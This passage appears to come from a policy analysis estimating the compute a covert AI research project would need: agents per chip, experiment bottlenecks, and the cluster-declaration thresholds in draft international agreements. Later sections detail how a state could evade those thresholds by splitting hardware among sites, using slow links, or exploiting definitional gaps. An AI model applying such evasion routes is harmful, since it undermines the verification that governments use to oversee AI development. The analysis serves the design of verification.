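Some of that work fails, and some succeeds only with human help. OpenAI reports that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over half of their successes on longer tasks still needed that help. A company with thousands of staff can provide it, but a covert project would struggle to. Suppose a cluster of 1,000 H100e runs 23,000 agents that complete 16,000 day-long tasks every day, half of them with one intervention, and a supervisor can handle 50 interventions a day. The project would then need about 160 supervisors.

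Agents also duplicate each other's work, because copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Human researchers repeat each other's work too, so only the agents' extra duplication matters when comparing the two.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human workweeks of effort per agent per week | 0.45 | 1.4 | 4.5 | GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks |
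| Share of attempts that can succeed | 50% | 70% | 90% | Assumption |
| Share of those that need no human help, or get it | 30% | 45% | 90% | Middle from OpenAI's data, others assumed |
| Share left after extra duplication | 30% | 60% | 90% | Assumption |
| Human researchers per agent | 0.02 | 0.26 | 3.3 | Product of the rows above |

By this estimate, 100,000 copies do the work of between 2,000 and 330,000 researchers, with a middle estimate of 26,000. In the middle case, a cluster of 1,000 H100e made of GB300s would do the work of about 6,000 researchers, and one made of H200s about 360. The range is so wide that the middle is only a rough guide. The factors are unlikely to be all at their worst or all at their best, though a project with very few staff might well be near the low end for human help.

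The conversion also covers only tasks that agents can do. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that if AI systems take over 95% of the tasks in AI research, people can concentrate on the other 5%, which then gets 20 times as much human effort as before. If those remaining tasks are essential, a covert project with 100 human researchers could do the work of at most 2,000, however many agents it ran. High-level planning, which OpenAI's agents still do very little of, may be one of the last tasks to be automated.

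Even real researchers each add less as their number grows, because people try the best ideas first and many end up working on the same ones. If, for illustration, ten times as many workers make progress five times as fast, then 100,000 workers make progress about 3,000 times as fast as one. The fivefold figure is a guess, but with almost any plausible value, the first thousand agents add much more than the last thousand.

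Agents have some advantages that a team of people lacks. Eth and Davidson note that an agent can work out a research plan and then copy itself to carry it out, so the copies all start with the same understanding of the plan. An agent can also go back to a saved version of itself, or run faster on the most urgent tasks. The table leaves out these advantages because nobody has a good estimate of how much they matter.

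### Three published estimates

Writing for the research group Forethought in March 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated that the hardware used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each writing about ten words a second. They estimated that the number would reach many millions within a few years, because the compute used for training grows faster than the compute needed to run each copy. If a company has 100 times as much compute for training, the standard rule is to make the model only about ten times as large, so the larger hardware can run about ten times as many copies.

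They also warned that the first systems able to automate AI research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Later evidence is more favorable, at least for software. On Epoch AI's numbers, GPT-5 needed 3 to 33 tokens per token of human thought on METR's tasks. But GPT-5 could do these tasks, and the warning was about the hardest parts of research, where the ratio may be much higher.

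The AI 2027 forecast, released in April 2025, described a fictional leading company that would use 6% of its compute, or 400,000 H100e, to run research agents in early 2027. That would support 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second each, rising to 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second by the end of the year. In early 2027 the company would run less than one agent per H100e, far below the measured rates. This is partly because the agents are fast and partly because the forecast assumed a model that takes as much compute to run as one with 10 trillion active parameters, about 200 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has.

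*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's later review of its own forecast, found that compute growth was mostly on pace but the speed-up of research by AI was behind. Overall, events were moving at 58 to 66% of the forecast pace. Anthropic's 30,000 agents in August 2026 were a tenth of what the forecast gave its fictional company for early 2027. Hardware probably didn't limit the number. At the rate measured on GB300s, 30,000 agents would need only about 1,300 H100e if Claude needed as little compute as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it probably doesn't. A hidden cluster of that size could run as many agents as Anthropic's main platform did, though with a weaker model.

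Epoch AI made the largest estimate, in October 2025. It estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100e for running models, enough for 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that by 240,000 tokens per human day gives 80 million workers. Dividing it instead by GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. It also tried the older method of dividing compute by the computing power of a human brain and got only 100,000.

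The 7 million figure was not a forecast of how many agents OpenAI would use for research, and the company's later data show that it used far fewer. The data give 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. Even if OpenAI's research organization had 10,000 people, which is about Epoch AI's estimate for the employees of all the leading AI companies together, that rate would produce only 31,000 agent-workdays a day, less than half a percent of 7 million. OpenAI counts every eight hours of running time as an agent-workday, regardless of what the agent achieved.

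The three estimates differ mostly because one counts slow copies of a model, another counts fast copies of a huge model, and the third counts human workdays of output. None of them is a good guide to a covert project unless you know what speed and model it assumes.

### Cheaper tokens and hungrier agents

The price of a given level of ability kept falling in 2026. In May, Epoch AI rated Kimi K2.6 close to the level GPT-5 had reached the previous August. GPT-5 was priced at $10 per million output tokens and Kimi K2.6 at $4. But Epoch AI guesses that about half of the price of OpenAI's models is gross margin, while Kimi sells for close to what it costs to run. If so, the running cost fell only from about $5 to $4 per million output tokens. The operators of a hidden cluster would pay the running cost, so they would have gained much less than the drop in price suggests.

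Better software has also reduced the hardware needed. The Information's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half* (2026) reported in June that secret optimizations had cut the cost of running OpenAI's models by more than half. A covert project with the same methods could run about twice as many agents on the same chips, with no change visible from outside. Hardware gains are harder to get in secret because they require new chips. NVIDIA says its new Vera Rubin racks deliver up to 30 times the output per megawatt of GB300 racks when agents run at 160 tokens per second.

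Agents use far more tokens than before. According to Willison's (2026) reading of OpenAI's chart, the median researcher's daily usage rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and $600 in August. Willison's best guess is that the last jump came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. One developer's autonomous coding agents ran up a $1.3 million bill in one month, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. Requests are also much longer. Epoch AI cites an average of about 6,000 input tokens across general use, while the median in SemiAnalysis's coding sessions was 142,000, although those sessions came from heavy users.

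These figures measure total use, which rises when agents take on more or harder work as well as when they become wasteful. They don't show whether the same task needs more tokens than it did a year ago. A model that thinks longer may complete a task that an older one would have failed, in which case the extra tokens are useful.

A cluster can run twice as many agents if each token takes half as much compute, but those agents complete a tenth as many tasks if each task takes ten times as many tokens. *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research* describes trends that could support 25-fold yearly growth in the AI population. That figure does not account for any rise in tokens per task, which would slow the growth in useful work. A covert project that could not add chips would also lose the part of the growth that comes from new hardware.

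A real project also couldn't use its whole cluster for agents, because it would need compute for experiments, which AI 2027 expects to be the scarcer input. If a covert project followed that forecast and gave 6% of its compute to running agents, a cluster of 100,000 H100e would have 6,000 H100e for them. That would still support 8,400 agents on H200s, or about 140,000 on GB300s.

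## The hardware needed for experiments and training

Research agents can produce ideas very quickly, but an idea for improving a model is only a guess until someone trains a model with it. Toner and colleagues describe fields in which even top experts cannot find the answer by reasoning alone and must use the result of one experiment to design the next, and AI research is largely such a field.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats inference compute, experiment compute and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks, alongside human labor and data. Having plenty of one may not make up for a shortage of another.

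Some experiments also have to be large, because a method that helps a small model may fail in a big one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of methods that worked for OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 but might be bad for its 2023 model GPT-4. As the leading models grow, the experiments that test ideas for them may have to grow too.

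The number of ideas a hidden cluster can test depends heavily on how large each experiment must be. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is informative, then testing one idea for a model like Grok 4 takes about 40 H100e-years. A cluster of 1,000 H100e could run 25 such tests a year, and a cluster of 100,000 could run 2,500. If tests have to be at a hundredth of full scale, the smaller cluster could run only two or three a year. Real clusters would run somewhat fewer tests, because these numbers assume 40% of rated speed, and experiments lose more time than final runs to failed jobs, debugging and waiting.

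### How companies divide their compute

OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion in 2024 on compute for running its models, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. It spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, basic research and unreleased models.

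In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) checked whether two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, showed the same pattern. Both disclosed their spending on research compute when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations each released model took to train, assuming a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Dividing each company's spending by that price, and then by the number of hours in the period it covers, gives a rough number of chips.

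| Company | Research and development compute in a year | Share for final training runs | Chips the money would rent for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 190,000–380,000 H100e |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8,200–16,400 H100e |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 5,400–10,700 H100e |

All the shares are uncertain, and MiniMax's depends heavily on its video models. Without them, it falls to about 12%.

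The two Chinese companies did a year's research with roughly as much hardware as one data center building can hold. But they were following other companies, and a follower can read what the leaders publish, train on the output of their models, or learn from them that something is possible. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. If followers need fewer experiments, they should use a larger share of their compute for final training runs. MiniMax seems to, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, so the evidence that followers need fewer experiments is weak.

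Later figures also show how much compute goes to work other than final training runs. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute grew to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. It puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research and development compute and $2.7 billion for running its models.

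In 2026 OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. The companies with the most research agents are still buying compute on this scale, which suggests that agents don't replace it, though much of it will serve customers.

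### The bottleneck argument

If agents can't replace compute, a small hidden cluster can't get very far, however clever its agents are. The argument has four premises:

1. Progress in AI methods takes research labor and experiments, and experiments take compute.
2. Better planning saves some compute, but only up to a point. Past that point, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra compute.
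3. Ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last.
4. The amount of compute is fixed.

It follows that adding agents speeds up research for a while, until it reaches a maximum pace and then slows down.

There is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues point to industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research. A fixed amount of compute also describes a hidden project better than a company, which can openly buy more. The main dispute is how far labor can replace compute.

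### Ten times the labor on the same chips

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is research labor and α is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Compute and labor are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

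Suppose K and L both start at 1 and α is 0.5, so that Y is also 1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1. Ten times the labor raises Y to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. As labor grows without limit, the 0.05 shrinks toward zero and Y approaches its maximum of 2.

| σ | ρ | Research effort with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times the labor | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 0.61 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |
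| 1 (the dividing line) | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.83 (weak complements) | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 (complements) | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 (strong complements) | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 (perfect complements) | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The elasticity of substitution between compute and labor makes an enormous difference when labor increases a thousandfold. When labor increases tenfold, the difference is modest unless the two are nearly perfect complements. The starting point also matters. Setting α to 0.5 assumes that a little more labor and a little more compute would initially help equally, which would be quite a coincidence because compute has grown much faster than the number of researchers.

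In a covert project, the agents and the experiments share the hidden chips. A project with a tenth of the chips therefore has a tenth of both inputs and a tenth of the research effort, whatever σ is. Whitfill and Wu then raise research effort to a power λ, which is at most 1 because people and agents working in parallel get in each other's way. In Plan A's scenario, a 200-fold cut in chips slowed research about 23-fold, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.6.

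The elasticity of substitution between labor and compute becomes important once better software lets the same chips run more agents or smarter ones. If labor and compute are complements, research effort has a ceiling proportional to the number of chips, so a verifier that knows a cluster's size can roughly estimate how much research it can do. If they are substitutes, there is no such ceiling, and the verifier can infer much less from the cluster's size.

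### Estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for AI companies using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If a 1% fall in the relative price of compute leads companies to use more than 1% more compute per employee, compute and labor are substitutes.

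Using raw compute as the input, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. Each experiment therefore takes more compute as models grow. With this input, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same companies' data therefore imply either that labor can easily replace compute or that it can't do so at all, depending on which input is used.

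Both estimates are fragile. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, as they acknowledge. It also means that only the number of employees varies once the analysis controls for training compute. The raw-compute estimate is sensitive to how they price compute. One alternative gives 0.89, which is on the complements side of 1, but only by about one standard error. Using only data from 2020 onward gives 1.49.

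The choice matters because it changes Whitfill and Wu's condition for an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway improvement on fixed hardware. They use φ for the effect of past progress on new progress, where a value above 1 means that ideas get easier to find. If compute and labor are substitutes, φ + λ must be above 1 for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu think is possible. If compute and labor are complements, φ alone must be above 1, which they consider fairly implausible.

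### Forethought's reply

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies to an earlier version of the argument, in which Epoch AI took an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing. At that value, even unlimited labor could make research only about six times as fast. Economists' estimates for various industries imply maximum speedups of 2 to 100 times.

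Forethought objects that such estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas AI could increase research labor by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure only the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that research would go six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one.

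Bottlenecks also tend to look weaker in estimates that cover longer periods, perhaps because companies have time to reorganize around whatever they have most of. Fast-thinking agents could reorganize in days or weeks. Forethought also lists ways to save compute that have no close equivalent in a factory, such as running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early and improving the software around a model instead of the model itself.

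Its strongest objection is probably that fixed compute doesn't mean a fixed number of experiments. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. A skeptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. But Forethought points out that the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute over the past decade, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet progress didn't slow.

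This makes it unlikely that σ is close to zero. It is weaker evidence about a hidden cluster, because companies were adding researchers and compute throughout that decade, and nobody has observed a leading laboratory working for years on a fixed set of chips.

Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which means that a shortage of compute would hardly slow the early stages of a speedup but could stop it later. Forethought estimates a 10 to 40% chance that AI systems could raise effective training compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips, by a factor of at least 100,000 within a year on fixed hardware. A project that did this with 1,000 H100e could train as if it had at least 100 million H100e and the old methods.

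*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by roughly 9% since coding agents arrived, and that figure has been rising.

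### Can good judgment replace compute?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests part of the argument directly by measuring how much experiment compute good judgment can save. It uses eight new research tasks, such as choosing training data, training language models and defending models against hostile prompts. The AI model being tested describes experiments in words and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every run, writes the code and runs it on a single H100. Each attempt has 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours in total.

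Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits with the same coding model. At least two experts tried each task. A model's score is based on how much chip time it needs to match the best human result.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best humans (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It would therefore typically need about 17 hours of chip time to match what a person achieved with 40. An average attempt cost $282 for the model, including chip time, and $9,123 for a human, including wages. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that.

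The quality of the models' final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no recent acceleration. The newest models mostly reach a good answer sooner. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any human submission. The tasks also come with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. On four tasks where the models couldn't see how their work would be scored, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop.

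One of their tests bears on whether thinking can replace compute. They had Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting for results, and it used its chip time 1.38 times as efficiently, at 53% more total cost. This is only weak evidence, because the confidence interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes no gain.

Cunningham and colleagues left research taste out of their 9% figure. If TasteVal's recent trend applies to leading laboratories, taste alone makes experiment compute about 15% more productive for each point on the capabilities index. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that this would be enough for self-sustaining progress over most of the range Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, if AI directs all the experiments. They call this a naive extrapolation. TasteVal also runs on one chip, so it is weak evidence about experiments that need thousands.

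Better judgment would help a covert project reach a fixed dangerous capability, or get ahead if everyone else had stopped, but it would not help the project catch up with declared companies that use equally good models.

### Starting from an existing model

A project that has a good model's weights (its parameters) can run the model without training anything. It could download open weights or steal closed ones. Epoch AI found in 2025 that frontier abilities reached open models small enough to run on a personal computer in less than a year.

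For a model like Grok 4, this saves about 40,000 H100e-years of training, as well as the experiments that led to the model. At OpenAI, everything other than the final runs cost about nine times as much as those runs.

To improve on the copied model, the project has to do its own training. It can train the existing model further, which usually takes much less compute than starting again, but a change to the model's basic design generally requires a new run. Forethought points out that training each new generation could take months, which would delay even a project whose agents had plenty of good ideas. If the project could steal each new model as it appeared, it would again avoid the compute needed to train one itself.

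### The combined footprint

The table below gives the rough minimum hardware for a year's work in two cases, one optimistic for the project and one pessimistic. In the optimistic case, the project follows the frontier as MiniMax does, starts from existing weights, and runs its experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as MiniMax did. In the pessimistic case, it does original research on the scale of OpenAI's in 2024 and trains a model like Grok 4 from scratch. Both estimates use the high price of $3 per chip-hour, which gives the fewest chips for a given budget.

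Both columns assume the agents do the work of 1,000 human researchers, at the middle rate of 0.26 researchers per agent. The optimistic project uses GB300s and the pessimistic one uses H200s. At the extreme rates, the agents would need anywhere from 13 to 36,000 H100e. A state might also misuse some of its declared compute to serve a hidden cluster, so the cluster could be smaller than these totals.

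| Use | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 170 H100e | 2,800 H100e |
| Experiments | 1,800 H100e | 170,000 H100e |
| Training | 1,200 H100e | 40,000 H100e |
| Total | about 3,200 H100e | about 210,000 H100e |
| Power for the whole site | about 3.5 MW | about 300 MW |

In both cases the agents need only a few percent of the chips. The optimistic project also depends on having other developers whose methods it can copy. Under a halt, it could copy everything already known but would then have to find new methods itself, which would push its hardware needs toward those in the pessimistic column. It might have plenty of time for this, though. Spread over five years, the pessimistic project's work would take about 42,000 H100e and 60 megawatts.

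## Cluster sizes that draft agreements would require states to declare

An agreement meant to catch even the optimistic project, which uses 3,200 H100e, needs a declaration threshold well below that number, because a state could divide the hardware among several sites. The published drafts that set such a threshold put it between 16 and 1,000 H100e. But some of their most prominent numbers limit the size of a training run, not how many chips a state may hold undeclared.

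### Training runs and installed hardware

A cap in FLOP limits the computation that goes into one model, while a threshold in FLOP/s or H100e applies to hardware regardless of how it is used.

Lawmakers have mostly set thresholds in FLOP. The EU's AI Act does this, as did a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, that required registration of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft treaty, would regulate AI systems above 10^21 FLOP and ban them above 10^24. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls compute thresholds one of the best available ways to identify potentially high-risk models. FLOP thresholds suit laws about models, but they could miss a covert research effort that never trains a large one.

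Research agents can use an existing model, and their experiments are mostly small training runs. In the optimistic project, the 1,800 H100e set aside for experiments would perform about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. That is enough for about 45 experiments if each uses 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute in Grok 4's training run. A cap of 10^25 FLOP per run would allow all of these experiments, although together they would use more than twice that amount.

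A cap could in principle cover all the computation behind a model. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, part of a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, would count every computation that could have changed a model's output, tracing back to the last significant human contribution. Trial models that people discarded on their own judgment would not count. Read literally, the rule would count trials that AI agents chose between, along with the agents' own computation. A year of experiments on the scale of OpenAI's in 2024 would use roughly 2 × 10^27 FLOP, twice Aguirre's cap. But a verifier would need a full record of the research to calculate this total, and a covert project would not hand one over.

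A threshold on hardware is much simpler to apply because nobody needs to establish what the chips were computing. A state breaks the agreement if it has a cluster above the threshold and hasn't declared it.

### The drafts on one scale

The strictest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require states to register every cluster above 16 H100e within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. Each entry would give the location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected.

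*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in this draft with those in three other proposals. The first is *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), a plan for dealing with the risk of extinction from AI for at least 20 years. The second is Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, which sets out its limits in the chapter "How to not build AGI". The third is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025).

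The table converts their figures at 10^15 FLOP/s per H100e, the 16-bit rate. Counting 8-bit operations instead would halve the H100e figures for *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre. Scher and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, which gives the same result for an H100 in either format. The last column is based on the rates measured on H200s and GB300s, assuming the cluster runs only agents.

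| Draft | Limits on one training run | Thresholds on hardware | In H100e | Agents on a cluster just inside the lowest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring above 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24 | Registration and monitoring above 16 H100e | 16 | 22–370 |
| *A Narrow Path* | License above 10^25 FLOP, ban above 10^27 | License above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 | 100 and 10,000 | 140–2,300 |
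| Keep the Future Human | Registration above 10^25 FLOP, ban above 10^27 | Regular remote permission above 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 1,400–23,000 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None | No limit |

A state that wanted 3,200 H100e without declaring any would need 4 clusters just under Aguirre's threshold, 33 just under the one in *A Narrow Path*, or 200 with 16 H100e each. A single rack of 72 GB300s, which counts as about 180 H100e, would need registration under MIRI's draft and a license under *A Narrow Path*, but would be far below Aguirre's threshold.

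Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^20 FLOP/s, or 100,000 H100e, as a strict limit in Aguirre's plan. Aguirre's essay applies this limit to how fast a single AI system may run, so a company could own far more hardware and divide it among several systems. The essay describes a system as connected neural networks and other software, which suggests that a large group of agents sharing their results would count as one. Even then, at the rate measured on GB300s, the limit would allow a research workforce of 2.3 million agents.

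Koopmanschap and Barten also say that Al Ramiah and colleagues set a strict limit of 10^25 FLOP. Koopmanschap worked on both papers and presumably knows what was intended. But in its discussion of thresholds, the earlier paper mentions 10^25 FLOP only as an example of a threshold that regulatory proposals often cite, and says that crossing one triggers closer scrutiny. Besides FLOP caps, it would have manufacturers register each high-performance chip, however few a buyer has.

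The ban in *A Narrow Path* is strict by today's standards. If it applies to whole sites, the 19,000 H100e in the first building at Horinger would already be nearly twice the limit.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A instead seeks declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI compute, according to Friedman in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The scenario has 200 million H100e worldwide, so the remaining 1% would be 2 million, four times the size of its Chinese covert project. Much of that would presumably be in small clusters with innocent owners. Still, a percentage target allows more undeclared compute as the world's stock grows, and it requires a reliable estimate of that stock. Friedman objects that the parties would still have to trust each other's baseline declarations.

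### Why 16 H100e

MIRI's draft would require states to declare any "covered chip cluster", which it originally defined as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with more than 16 H100e. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owner has networked them to work together. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would therefore not have to be declared, but adding a third in the same building would make all three a covered cluster.

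The threshold of 16 H100s follows mainly from the draft's limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at half of the rated speed, which is optimistic but realistic. At that speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in two years. A run like Grok 4's would take about 1,000 years. At the slower speed used in the earlier sections, 40% of the 16-bit rate, the last two figures rise to about 5 and 2,500 years.

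This gives less protection against a project that starts from an existing model. The draft bans further training of such models using more than 10^23 FLOP, an amount 16 H100s could reach in 73 days.

Scher and colleagues also wanted the limit not to affect ordinary people. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. They think a cluster this small poses little risk as long as the agreement also bans research into better methods. Without such a ban, they expect the computation needed to reach a given ability to fall by about two-thirds each year, based on past trends. The limit would have to drop to about 5 H100e after one year and below one H100e after three to give the same protection.

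A higher threshold would be easier to enforce. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. Scher and colleagues say they chose 16 partly because lower limits would be even less feasible, though they leave open a later cut to 8. They also suggest phasing in the rule, with clusters above 100,000 H100e declared in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30, but this would give owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them.

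A limit that inspectors can't reliably enforce may still be useful. If they found an undeclared cluster of 500 H100e, its existence alone would violate MIRI's draft agreement. Under Aguirre's threshold, the owner could say the cluster was too small to need permission, and the inspectors would have to show that it was part of something larger.

### Is the limit too strict?

When MIRI presented the agreement online, one reader said the limit of 16 H100s was a bit too low. Assuming 16-bit training at half speed, the reader calculated that such a cluster would need 1,981 years to match the largest training runs. Since those runs had not caused a catastrophe, the reader thought it would be enough to set the limit so that a cluster would need about 50 years to match them. Allowing for a tenfold improvement in methods, that works out to 64 H100s.

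One of the agreement's drafters replied that 8-bit training would halve these times. They disagreed more about what the limit should prevent. The reader wanted to keep small clusters from matching the frontier at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while MIRI wants to keep them below 10^24 FLOP, a level that several openly available models had already passed. At MIRI's assumed speed, 64 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months.

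Other readers questioned the assumptions. One pointed out that methods had improved far more than tenfold over the past 50 years, so the allowance was probably too small. Another noted that a frontier training run wouldn't fit in the memory of so few chips, which supports a looser limit.

Another objection applies to any limit of this kind. One commenter thought it possible to build superintelligence with only 10^20 FLOP, which is about 28 hours' work for one H100. No government could enforce a rule against that, so the commenter wanted a plan that didn't depend on one. MIRI sets limits low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system needs. That is a reasonable argument for caution, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be 16 and not lower.

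That exchange was only about training. For research agents, the difference between the two limits is modest. A cluster of 64 H100e could run between 90 and 1,500 agents, and the optimistic project would need 50 such clusters instead of 200 at the lower limit. The higher limit would also give the verifier fewer small clusters to register and monitor. But 50 sites are easier to keep secret than 200, so the choice depends on how much each extra site adds to the risk of exposure.

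### The memory test

In April 2026 MIRI changed the definition. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that a state could have trained a large model on many small clusters, each below the limit. The agreement already banned this, but anyone caught with one of the clusters could have denied that it was part of a larger operation.

Under the new definition, a cluster is also covered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates, from a simulation of training across many sites, that this change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites.

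Those figures apply to training, but the test also limits research agents, which need a lot of memory. Newer chips tend to have more memory relative to their computing capacity than the H100. Six GB300s count as about 15 H100e, so the old definition allowed them. At 288 gigabytes each, they exceed the new memory limit, and an owner can keep only four. At the measured rate, that cuts the agents from about 345 to 230, though both figures may be too high because the rate was measured on full racks.

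The change also rules out some models. Kimi K2.6 takes 500 gigabytes and still fits on an undeclared cluster. Stored the same way, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take about 1,400 gigabytes, which is too much even without counting the memory the agents need.

Al Ramiah and colleagues had considered the speed of memory and of the connections between chips. They decided these measures were useful for secondary checks but too complex and variable to trigger a pause. MIRI's test is simpler because it counts only how much memory the chips have, which an inspector can look up for each model of chip.

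### Two clusters in neighboring buildings

A state could put 15 H100e in each of two neighboring buildings. MIRI's definition doesn't specify how close together chips must be to count as in the same place, and its example covers only servers in one building. A fast cable between the buildings would make the two clusters count as one. Without one, they count together only if they are networked to share work.

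The speed limit of 25 gigabits per second was chosen with training in mind. It is faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center, but training large models usually takes much faster links. Agents need far less bandwidth than training does. At 30 tokens per second each, 370 agents write about 11,000 tokens per second, which as plain text is roughly a third of a megabit per second, or about 1/70,000 of the limit. Two groups of agents could therefore exchange everything they wrote over a home internet connection.

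If they did, the definition would cover the clusters because they would be sharing work, but a verifier would have to prove that they were. Other clauses help a little by barring states from breaking up clusters to avoid declaring them or moving chips between sites to defeat monitoring. Proving either violation would take evidence of what the owner intended. A rule that added up all of an owner's chips within a certain distance would be easier to apply.

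Aguirre's threshold has a larger gap, because it applies only to clusters with high-speed connections. Twenty racks of GB300s in one hall would hold about 3,600 H100e. If only slow links joined the racks, each rack might count as a separate cluster of 180 H100e and need no permission. MIRI's definition would cover the whole hall because the chips are in the same place. Aguirre also has a separate reporting rule for anyone operating a model at more than 10^18 FLOP/s. That rule might cover the hall too, but it relies on the operator to report.

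### Consumer graphics cards

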